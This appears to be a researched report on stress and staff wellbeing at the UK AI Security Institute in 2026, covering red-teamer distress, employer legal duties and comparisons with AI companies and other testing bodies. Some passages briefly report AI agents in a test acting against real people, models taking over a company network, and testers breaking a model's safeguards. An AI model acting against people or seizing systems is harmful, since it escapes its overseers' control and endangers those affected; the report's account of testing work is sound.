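AISI faces similar conditions, with late testing and unwelcome findings. But these red teamers mostly worked for the companies whose products they tested or for contractors, whereas AISI's managers have no product to sell. The interviewees were also young, 26 on average, and more than half had done the work for less than a year. Ren and colleagues found some of them through other participants and did not measure symptoms, so the study describes the distress but can't show how common it is.

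Two of the 17 had worked on government projects, which is the closest this research comes to studying government AI testers. One tried to make a government chatbot use words from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. That work is very different from testing whether a model can take over a company's network.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming can harm people in a way that viewing bad material does not. A red teamer often has to imagine being an extremist or an abuser and then persuade the model to help. The paper contains no new data and relies on research about similar activities. In one experiment, volunteers showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual person they knew was not real. They still showed some stress, though less, when the "person" was only text on a screen.

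Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. Distress is not inevitable, since red teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the work. Only some of AISI's work involves role-play. An expert has to think like an attacker to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, but a colleague reading the record of an automated cyber test mostly does not.

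### Moderators and others who handle distressing or secret material

Researchers know more about content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts from online platforms. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Some of the posts show extreme violence or sexual abuse.

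Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often had more lasting distress. They also write that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress, but the word "only" suggests a mistake in the figure, so it is better not to rely on it. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. A single case shows that the job can have this result, but it can't show how often that happens.

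Research on police officers and social workers, who can develop trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, is older and more extensive. A review of lawyers with traumatised clients also found that such symptoms were common. Most cyber and biology testers do not meet or see real victims as these workers do, so the research applies mainly to the few AISI staff who might encounter material involving real victims, for example in work on child sexual abuse.

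Moderators and AISI's testers are more alike in the secrecy of their work. Many moderators sign confidentiality agreements and seldom learn whether their work protected anyone. Similarly, a tester who helps fix a weakness before release may never be able to tell friends about it. But these studies do not separate the effect of secrecy from that of the images. Intelligence analysts would be a better comparison for secrecy, since some of them handle secrets about serious threats without viewing graphic material, though Pendse and colleagues do not examine them.

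### Whether moral injury fits people who warn

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Psychologists have studied it mainly in soldiers. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each veteran had experienced.

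A tester's job seems at first to protect against this, because the tester did not build the model, cannot stop its release and has warned the people who can. Someone who believes a company is acting recklessly may be angry or frightened without feeling guilty.

The idea could apply to testers who fail to prevent harm. A tester might report a dangerous ability and then watch the company release the model anyway. If the tester could do nothing more, guilt would be hard to justify, though people often feel it regardless. The idea fits better if the tester dropped a test to meet the deadline and later learned that it would have revealed the problem. It also fits better if testers come to believe that their work makes an unsafe release look respectable, because they would then see themselves as taking part in it.

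The July 2026 incident may be an example of direct involvement, because AISI's own test led agents to act against real people. Some staff may have felt responsible, but AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the incident is very different from what soldiers experience.

The reported facts fit fear better than moral injury. The Financial Times's sources described alarm about future harm, whereas moral injury involves guilt or shame over something that has already happened. None of the available accounts of the article mentions guilt or shame among AISI's staff.

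Pendse and colleagues also discuss compassion fatigue, a loss of feeling for others because of one's work, which may be a closer comparison. It can develop in social workers who think they make little difference. A tester who finds a way past the safeguards of every new model could become similarly discouraged, although the people at risk are strangers in an imagined future rather than clients the tester meets.

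### Surveys of AI safety researchers

In a June 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg described a survey of people working on AI risk, animal welfare and other causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had also spoken to therapists with clients in this kind of work.

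| Reported experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about work | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to productivity | 52% |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Greenberg reported that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, so most of the strain was of a kind that people can keep working with. If AISI's staff were similar, the number on sick leave would greatly understate how many were struggling. Greenberg also noted that "burnout" can mean different things to different people, so 59 per cent is not the share who would meet the WHO's description.

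The guilt in the survey may be closer to over-commitment than to moral injury. Rodriguez described a feeling among people in this work that every evening of board games or week of holiday is time not spent preventing a disaster.

Greenberg gave no response rate with these results, which is a serious gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people received the survey and 100 answered, of whom 59 reported burnout. The true share could then be anywhere from 12 per cent (59 out of 500), if none of the other 400 had burnout, to 92 per cent (459 out of 500), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figures don't narrow the range. Even with a random sample, 60 to 110 answers would leave a margin of error of about 9 to 12 percentage points.

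The bias could make the figures too high or too low. A survey about psychological difficulties attracts people who have them, while the most exhausted may lack the energy to answer or may have left the field. The headline figures also combine AI with other causes, so they do not give a separate rate for AI safety researchers, let alone for testers in government.

The results Greenberg described had no comparison group. Long hours, short contracts and competition for a few good jobs are common in research, and could produce many of the same answers among young scientists who don't think about human extinction. A fairer test would compare answers to the same questions from AISI's testers and from government researchers who have similar pay and deadlines but work on less frightening subjects.

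## How the Institute responded and what an employer must do

Counselling is the only response described in the available accounts, and AISI may not have provided it. Neither Fisher nor 이 reported who arranged or paid for the sessions, which could have come from a service for civil servants, the National Health Service or private therapists.

A search in early December 2026 found no statement about the leave from AISI, the Cabinet Office or a minister, and no change to workload, staffing or support presented as a response. AISI may still have responded. Newspapers normally ask an organisation for comment before publishing such a story, so the article itself may include AISI's reply. A manager could also have brought in another tester without announcing it.

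The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists benefits such as hybrid working and at least 25 days' annual leave, but no counselling or other mental health support. This is weak evidence that it offers none, because government departments usually have a confidential helpline for staff and few employers advertise one to applicants. The page's description of who does well at the Institute may matter more. The Institute wants "mission-first owners" who look for a way forward when something blocks them. Such people may be prone to overcommit, so their managers have more reason to check that they take breaks.

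### Later decisions with other stated purposes

On 23 September, the day after the Financial Times article, the government announced that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month and become AISI's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives "personal circumstances" as the reason and does not mention staff stress. The timing is not evidence of a connection with the article, since such an appointment usually takes more than a day to arrange.

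Leung also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. It is a unit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). AISI staff were still repairing the testing systems after the July incident when their full-time technical head left. The government promised a new adviser for the prime minister, but its announcement did not name a new chief technology officer.

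The additional £120 million came a month later. HM Treasury presented it as money for testing, research and technical standards, not as relief for overworked staff. It could still ease the pressure if AISI hired more people to do the same tests. But developing standards is extra work, and the same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which may compete with AISI for biologists.

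Hiring also takes time. Applicants for AISI's technical jobs go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and some then need security vetting. AISI probably could not have used money announced in late October to hire many more testers before 2027.

### What the directors' letter shows

On 29 November AISI's director, de Zoete, and its director of research, Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that the prime minister had asked AISI to publish it. The letter came out the next day, when Burnham was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs.

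The directors warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

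By the end of November, AISI's leaders had publicly expressed one of the two concerns Fisher's sources had described. Burnham repeated the directors' conclusion to MPs, so the concern also had support at the top of government.

The letter does not show whether the directors were already as worried as their staff in September or whether the autumn's events persuaded them. Since September, AISI's testers had watched OpenAI's newest models take over the Zero Energy network. The NCSC had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

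Press accounts of the letter do not mention workload or wellbeing. An employer can agree that AI is dangerous without accepting that its working conditions make staff ill.

AISI came closest to acknowledging the time pressure in its *Technical primer*, a background paper published with the letter. The *Technical primer* explains that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safety measures. This point concerns the whole field rather than AISI's own schedule, and the paper adds that progress could also slow down.

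The letter makes it harder for managers to reassure an anxious tester that the danger is exaggerated. But it may also have encouraged some staff by showing that their results had reached the prime minister. Woollacott noted that the letter drew on AISI's own measurements of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing.

### The duty to assess stress

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their employees' mental and physical health as far as is "reasonably practicable". This means they must reduce a risk unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulations from 1999 also require employers to assess the risks of their work, including stress. Those with five or more employees must write down the main findings.

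A stress risk assessment examines the work, not one person's health. The HSE recommends five steps:

1. Learn the common causes of stress at work.
2. Gather evidence about who may be at risk, for example from absence records and a staff survey.
3. Discuss the results with staff and agree on solutions.
4. Write an action plan.
5. Check later whether the plan worked.

The HSE offers a free 35-question survey for the second step. An organisation of about 250 people could give it to everyone. But the results for a testing team of eight might reveal who had complained, so AISI would need to combine small teams' results or hold confidential discussions.

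The same duties apply to a government department, but the HSE has weaker powers to enforce them. It cannot prosecute the Crown, which legally employs civil servants, or serve it with a binding notice. It can instead issue a "Crown censure", a formal record that the evidence would have been strong enough to prosecute another employer. Individual civil servants do not share the Crown's immunity.

The HSE doesn't normally investigate a single case of stress. It will consider a complaint if there is evidence that a number of staff are affected, and it expects them to have raised the problem with their employer first. Employers have to report serious injuries to the HSE but not cases of work-related stress, so HSE records would not show how many stress cases AISI had.

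The July reorganisation did not suspend any of these duties, but it may have made it less clear who had to carry them out. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) describes the merger of much of DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade. AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office instead, so its staff may have been changing personnel departments and occupational health providers at about the time some of them became ill.

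Depression can count as a disability under the Equality Act 2010 if it substantially affects daily life and has lasted, or is likely to last, at least a year. The employer must then make reasonable adjustments, such as a lighter testing load, whether or not work caused the illness.

### When courts treat psychiatric harm as foreseeable

Civil servants can sue the Crown for negligence much as other employees can sue their employers. They have to show that psychiatric harm was foreseeable, that the employer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and that this failure caused the harm. A missing risk assessment can support a claim but is not enough on its own.

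The Court of Appeal set out the main principles in *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002). An employer is liable only if it could have foreseen harm to the particular employee, and the harm must be an illness, not just stress. An employer can usually assume that staff can cope with the normal pressures of their job unless it knows of a particular problem. The court regarded no occupation as inherently dangerous to mental health. Warning signs include an unusually heavy workload, complaints from the employee, and abnormal levels of sickness among people doing the same work.

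A first absence can change what the employer should foresee. In *Walker v Northumberland County Council* (1995), a social work manager had a breakdown and returned to work after the council promised him extra help. It soon withdrew the help, and he had a second breakdown. The judge decided that the council could not have foreseen the first breakdown but should have foreseen the second.

The word "stress" on a fit note can also count as a warning to the employer, though it is weak evidence of the cause. In *Barber v Somerset County Council* (2004), a teacher took three weeks off with sick notes for stress and depression. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the school's managers should have looked into the problem when he returned.

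In *Melville v Home Office* (2005), the Home Office lost to an employee who had shown no warning signs. The employee was a prison healthcare officer whose duties included recovering the bodies of prisoners who had killed themselves. The Home Office had recognised in its documents that such work could harm staff, but had not followed its own procedures for supporting them. The case would matter to AISI if its internal guidance described some kinds of testing as psychologically risky, most likely work on child sexual abuse material.

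AISI would find it hard to argue that an absence was unforeseeable if it followed several others in the same team, or if somebody relapsed after returning to an unchanged schedule. A tester who had seemed well and never complained would have a weaker claim. None of this shows that AISI has broken the law, since it may have taken every reasonable step.

Offering counselling gives an employer some legal protection. The judges in *Hatton* thought that an employer who offered a confidential counselling service was unlikely to breach its duty, but in *Intel v Daw* (2007) the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not always enough. The employee had repeatedly told managers about an excessive workload, which a few counselling sessions could not reduce.

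### The six standards for a testing team

The HSE groups the main causes of stress at work under six "management standards". These are guidance, not law, but employers often follow them to carry out the assessment. The measures in this table are examples, and AISI may already use some of them.

| Standard | What it covers | Possible measure for a testing team | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Workload, hours and surroundings | Plan tests for only 80% of the staff time available | AISI |
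| Control | How much say people have in their work | Agree in advance which tests to drop first | AISI |
| Support | Help from managers, colleagues and the organisation | Give each team a cleared person outside it to talk to | AISI, with government vetting staff |
| Relationships | Conflict and unacceptable behaviour | Record disagreements about how serious a result is | AISI |
| Role | Whether duties are clear and compatible | Name the official who must follow up each warning | AISI and ministers |
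| Change | How managers handle and explain changes | Tell staff what they will do if a model doesn't arrive | AISI |

The first measure would make the earlier invented example much easier to manage. The team would plan tests for only 64 of its 80 person-days. If two of the eight testers went on leave, the other six would have 60 person-days:

64 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.07

Each would have to do about 7 per cent more work than normal, instead of a third more. But AISI would plan a fifth fewer tests even when nobody was ill. Staff could use any spare time to repeat tests or check results, which are among the first things to suffer in a rush.

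Testers have little control over the release date, but they can decide which tests to skip. AISI's staff already write a test plan before they get access to a model, and they could rank the tests in it. Then nobody would have to decide alone, late in the evening before a deadline, which ones to drop. The ranking might also reduce guilt if a dropped test turned out to matter.

Secrecy makes it harder to support staff, because a tester who fears revealing too much may avoid talking about their work or not see a counsellor at all. A counsellor can help someone who isn't sleeping without knowing which model they tested. Written guidance on what staff can tell a counsellor would be an inexpensive addition to the measure in the table.

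The relationships standard is mainly about bullying and conflict, which none of the available accounts of the Financial Times article mention. In a testing team, people are more likely to disagree about whether a worrying result is real or comes from a fault in the test. If the final report includes the minority view, the person who raised the concern at least knows that others will see it.

Role is harder to address, because testers have no say over a model's release. A tester may wonder whether one more email or meeting would have changed the decision. If a named official had to raise each serious warning with the company and record its answer, testers would know when their responsibility ended.

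AISI's staff faced many changes in 2026, including the new parent department and the loss of access to an Anthropic model. The HSE expects employers to explain the reasons for changes, consult staff and give them a timetable. AISI could not have given a timetable for decisions made in Washington, but its managers could have planned other work in case a model was delayed.

### Counselling compared with changes to the work

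Reviews of trials differ on whether it is better to help individuals or to change their work. Richardson and Rothstein, in *Effects of Occupational Stress Management Intervention Programs* (2008), combined 36 experimental studies with 2,847 participants. Training based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, had by far the largest effect. Panagioti and colleagues, in *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (2017), combined 19 studies of 1,550 doctors and found that changing the work helped more than helping individuals.

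The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores normally vary. A larger number means a greater improvement.

| Review | Programme | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson and Rothstein | Cognitive behavioural training | 1.16 |
| Richardson and Rothstein | Relaxation training | 0.50 |
| Richardson and Rothstein | Changes to the organisation | 0.14 |
| Panagioti and colleagues | Help for individual doctors | 0.18 |
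| Panagioti and colleagues | Changes to doctors' work | 0.45 |

The average doctor in the programme would be less burnt out than about 67 per cent of doctors outside it if the effect were 0.45, and than about 57 per cent if it were 0.18.

The doctors' review is probably the better guide to the complaint about schedules at AISI, because it covered new shift patterns and lighter workloads and measured burnout in highly trained professionals. Richardson and Rothstein found few trials of organisational change, so their low figure for it is imprecise. Many of the studies in their review also measured outcomes such as anxiety, which training for individuals targets directly. But neither review directly compares organisational change with individual training, because most of the trials tested only one of them.

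A study closer to AISI's setting also supports changing the work. *Job control mediates change in a work reorganization intervention for stress reduction* (Bond and Bunce, 2001) covered 97 British civil servants, some of whom helped redesign their own work to have more choice in how they did it. A year later, their mental health had improved and they were taking less sick leave, and their greater control accounted for the improvement. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

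Evidence from ordinary workplaces is less encouraging about help aimed at individual workers. Fleming (*Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, 2024) analysed survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations. People who had used help such as resilience training and wellbeing apps were generally no better off than colleagues who had not. The survey captured only one point in time, so people who used the help may have been worse off to begin with.

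For people already on leave, the best evidence supports combining treatment with help at work, such as adjusted hours or tasks. *Interventions to improve return to work in depressed people*, a Cochrane review (Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues, 2020), found that this combination reduced sick leave by about 25 days per person over a year, with a plausible range of 12 to 38 days. In two studies of help at work alone, people took more sick leave than those who received the usual support, so changing the job is not a substitute for treatment. The review covered depression, and people with a milder stress reaction may need less help.

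These trials are least useful for the other reported cause, fear about what a technology may do to the world, because they tested remedies for overwork and ordinary strain.

### What needs developers or ministers

AISI could itself introduce most of the measures in the table of standards. These measures would help staff cope with a short testing period but would not make it longer.

Developers could help by giving AISI access sooner, warning it when a launch date moves, and making sure testers can examine the version the public will get. After AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's managers cannot control that kind of frustration, even by hiring more people.

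Ministers control AISI's budget and can propose a law that guarantees a minimum testing period. They can also press for access when another government obstructs it. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement. One principle, as Self reported, was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. This would relieve the testers only if it came with enough time for the checks. Burnham hoped to reach the agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, but the leaders' summit was not until that November, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

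Ministers could act sooner by reducing what they expect of AISI. If they let it skip some models or some kinds of test, its staff would have less work within weeks, without a new law or a developer's consent. The government would have to accept the risk of AISI missing something important.

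## How the strain compares with AI companies and other government testers

People who build AI models also face the two pressures that the Financial Times's sources described at AISI, tight schedules and alarm about AI. Other pressures are more particular to the Institute, such as pay far below industry levels and strict limits on speaking in public. There are no published figures for comparing illness rates, so the available evidence is about working conditions and what people have said about them.

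### The wider claim about AI companies

The Financial Times article also covered strain among staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It described a growing psychological burden on both the researchers who develop advanced AI and those who check its safety, and repeated cases of anxiety and burnout.

Such cases would be normal in companies of this size. At the national rate of about 2.6 per cent, a company with 5,000 employees would have roughly 130 people with work-related stress, depression or anxiety over a year. A count for each company would make the claim more informative, but the available accounts don't include one.

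The rest of the public record is a mix of protest resignations, fear and illness. Only medical leave is directly comparable with the claim about AISI, because people can resign in protest while healthy, or be frightened and still work normally.

### Resignations in protest

On 8 September 2026, two weeks before the Financial Times article, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company.

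In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the company had always been open about AI's risks and had built some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Anthropic also said it would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

Coxon left two months before his shares vested, according to hev mind's *I feel ya* (2026), a blog post that cites Time magazine. The post treats such departures as burnout. Coxon said he left because of the companies' conduct and the danger of the technology, so his departure is better described as protest, though he may also have been exhausted.

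David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also reported OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

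Besides the schedule, Robinson objected to releasing a product and then fixing its problems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He made the same complaint about OpenAI's culture in an interview with Simon for NPR, the US public radio network, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

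This is the closest parallel at an AI company to the complaint about schedules at AISI, because Robinson and AISI's testers worked towards some of the same launch dates. But he was describing a risk to the public, not to his own health.

On 5 October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese technology site Huxiu summarised their reasons, which ranged from fear of losing control of AI to objections to military work. Some thought they could study AI's effect on jobs better from outside. The interviewees had known about the dangers when they joined, but came to trust the companies' leaders less. The magazine chose people who had left, so the interviews can't show how common these views are among those who stayed.

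### Fear among people still at work

Coxon told the BBC on 13 September that his former colleagues were frightened too. Some were considering buying rural property in case society became unstable, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). This is second-hand evidence from a critic of the company. But Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He then clarified that Anthropic considered present systems unlikely to gain that kind of power.

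Gold and colleagues noted that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to regulate AI and slow its development. The letter shows that these employees were worried, but not whether they were losing sleep. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

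Some industry leaders rejected the warnings. Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly dismissed Coxon's claims. Both men disputed whether the fear is justified, which is not evidence against Coxon's claim that his colleagues felt it.

The alarm reported at AISI therefore looks like part of a wider reaction to the same technology. The sources' explanation also warrants some caution because frightened AI researchers had been in the news for two weeks before the Financial Times article. That coverage may have made people more likely to attribute a colleague's absence to fear about AI.

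### Medical leave at the companies

Most public information about illness at AI companies concerns executives, whose absence a company usually has to explain. In July 2026 the Chinese news site IT之家 reported several cases, citing Business Insider. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, stepped down because of prolonged stress and health problems. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life and could not keep up a start-up's pace.

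Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, took medical leave earlier in the year and later became a part-time adviser. Simo has a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting, so her leave is not evidence of work-related stress. Weng did not name her own illness.

A search in early December 2026 found no sickness absence figures for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Even with such figures, a comparison would be difficult because many of the companies' staff work in the United States, which has no fit note and no national right to paid sick leave. An employee there might resign or keep working when a British doctor would have signed them off.

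### Pay

AISI publishes its technical salaries in job advertisements such as *Misuse Red Team*, for a job that involves attacking models' safeguards. Each salary combines ordinary civil service pay with a technical allowance. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the civil service pay into a pension. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures, to the nearest £100.

| Level | Salary | Employer's pension contribution | Salary plus pension |
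|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 | £76,500–£86,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 | £98,700–£108,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 | £122,900–£132,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 | £146,600–£156,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £21,600 | £166,600 |

These salaries are high for the civil service but low for frontier AI research, where some AISI staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Company pay is harder to compare because much of it is in shares, which staff receive over several years and which can change in value. A hypothetical package of £2 million over four years would be worth £500,000 a year, three times AISI's top salary and pension combined.

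Pay also affects whether unhappy staff stay. A company researcher may stay to collect shares, while a tester at AISI can often earn more by leaving.

### Workload and influence

The longest reported hours are at the companies. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Ninety hours a week is almost 13 hours a day without a day off. These accounts cover only some employees and peak periods, so they don't show what a normal week is like.

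There is no comparable account of hours at AISI. An advertised job for a biology researcher requires at least nine days' work a fortnight, but this gives little indication of how long staff work in the days before a deadline. British law limits the working week to 48 hours on average, but employees can agree to work longer.

Working for the organisation that decides on a release doesn't always give company staff more influence over it, though they can raise a problem months before an outside tester sees the model. According to Huxiu, former employees complained that their leaders listened carefully and promised changes but did not make them. Robinson had a senior role in documenting the safety of 12 launches and still concluded that he could not fix the culture from inside.

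AISI's testers know from the start that somebody else decides whether to release a model. This may be less disappointing than joining an AI company to change it and learning only then that the decision is somebody else's.

### Freedom to speak

A civil servant could not easily do what Coxon did. The Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government impartially, whatever their own political beliefs, and forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. An official who posted criticism of the government's AI policy or described an unpublished test could face disciplinary action.

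The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for an official to make an unauthorised and damaging disclosure about defence or international relations, or to release information likely to help somebody commit an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act could cover a working cyber-attack or instructions for making a weapon, but it does not cover every embarrassing fact about AISI. It provides no general public interest defence.

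Officials can still raise concerns with managers, with specially nominated officers and, under the Code, with the independent Civil Service Commission. Whistleblowing law also protects them in some circumstances, though not if the disclosure itself is a crime. None of these rules stops a tester from telling a doctor or a friend that work is making them ill. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advertisement makes the job conditional on getting and keeping Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance, which gives whoever holds the job another reason for caution.

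Company employees face different risks. Huxiu noted that a company may let departing staff keep shares they have earned only if they promise not to criticise it. OpenAI abandoned that practice in 2024 after public criticism. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though Bot Mutiny found no reported connection with Robinson's departure. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

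Any comparison based on news reports is distorted because former company staff can post their reasons for leaving under their own names, while the only public account of distress at AISI came from anonymous sources. The lack of named AISI staff resigning in protest is therefore weak evidence that nobody has done so.

### CAISI and the European AI Office

CAISI would be the natural comparison for AISI, since it also tests models before release and has no power to demand access to them. By October 2026, the US government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. If CAISI spent as much per employee as AISI, it could afford about 30 people.

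CAISI had much more visible trouble with its leadership. In April 2026 the US government hired a director and dismissed him within days. Stanciuc reported in July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). According to Collins, nobody gave a public reason for Fall's departure (*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026), so the resignation is evidence of turnover but not of stress. In November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still serving as CAISI's acting director.

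CAISI's staff also became less able to share their work publicly. On 30 June, US senator Ted Budd asked the government to let CAISI resume publishing its model evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI had still not resumed by November. This could discourage researchers who wanted the public to see their results. AISI's staff continued to publish many of theirs.

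In October the White House planned to take over managing three senior CAISI officials. One official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press about similar changes anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. Their anonymity suggests some fear of speaking openly, but neither report describes anyone on stress leave.

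The European Union's AI Office is different because it has legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to enforce the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

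| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 | No figure found | More than 125 in 2025, including policy and legal staff |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million | No comparable figure found |
| Can require access to a model | No | No | Yes |
| Reported turnover | Some senior departures, no overall rate | Two directors left in 2026, other departures | No figure found |
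| Reported strain | Stress leave and low morale | None found | None found |
| Staff health figures | None found | None found | None found |

The last two rows do not show that AISI is a more stressful place to work than CAISI. AISI is larger and well known to British reporters, so a story about its staff is more likely to be reported. CAISI's few employees could all be under severe strain without any journalist hearing of it.

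A survey of all three organisations would help distinguish between the possible causes. If lack of power over companies is a major source of strain, the AI Office's evaluators should be less affected than AISI's. If the main cause is fear of what AI can do, legal powers should make much less difference.

### How exposed AISI is to losing specialists

AISI competes for staff with the companies it tests. Its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who could probably return. They can also join a growing number of independent testing organisations, some founded by former company staff.

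The Institute's leadership has changed too. Its careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director but does not give their reasons for leaving, which may have had nothing to do with stress. A search in early December found no overall turnover rate for AISI and no count of staff who had left for AI companies.

Some turnover is normal because many specialists see the job as a temporary "tour of duty". If AISI's 100 technical staff stayed for four years on average, it would need to replace about 25 a year, or 50 if they stayed for two. Experienced staff interview and train the replacements, so a modest increase in departures could take up much of their time.

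AISI has found ways to hire faster than most of government. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that AISI tested "Class Approvals", which speed up specialist recruitment while keeping the usual interview and oversight standards. The article also warns that rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance can discourage technical experts from working in government.

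Biology specialists may be the hardest to replace. In its summer advertisement, the chemical and biological team said it would "hugely scale" the range and complexity of its work over the next 12 months. But Developed Vetting normally requires about ten years of residence in Britain, which rules out many foreign researchers and leaves the team a small pool to recruit from.

The advertisement for the red team was open until 30 September, so AISI was still recruiting testers when the stress report appeared. By late November its careers page listed no open technical roles, despite the promise of another £120 million. The Institute may have filled its vacancies or been planning a new hiring round, so the empty listing is not good evidence of a freeze.

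Cavanaugh and Camilleri considered AISI's technical staff its most important asset and warned against overstretching them. The parliamentary committee also wrote that the government had to protect AISI's access to talent, and both warnings apply regardless of how many people were on leave in September.

### Whether AISI is still fit for purpose

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October article in the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The Institute keeps Britain in touch with AI development in the United States and China, but Taylor described it as "treading a delicate path".

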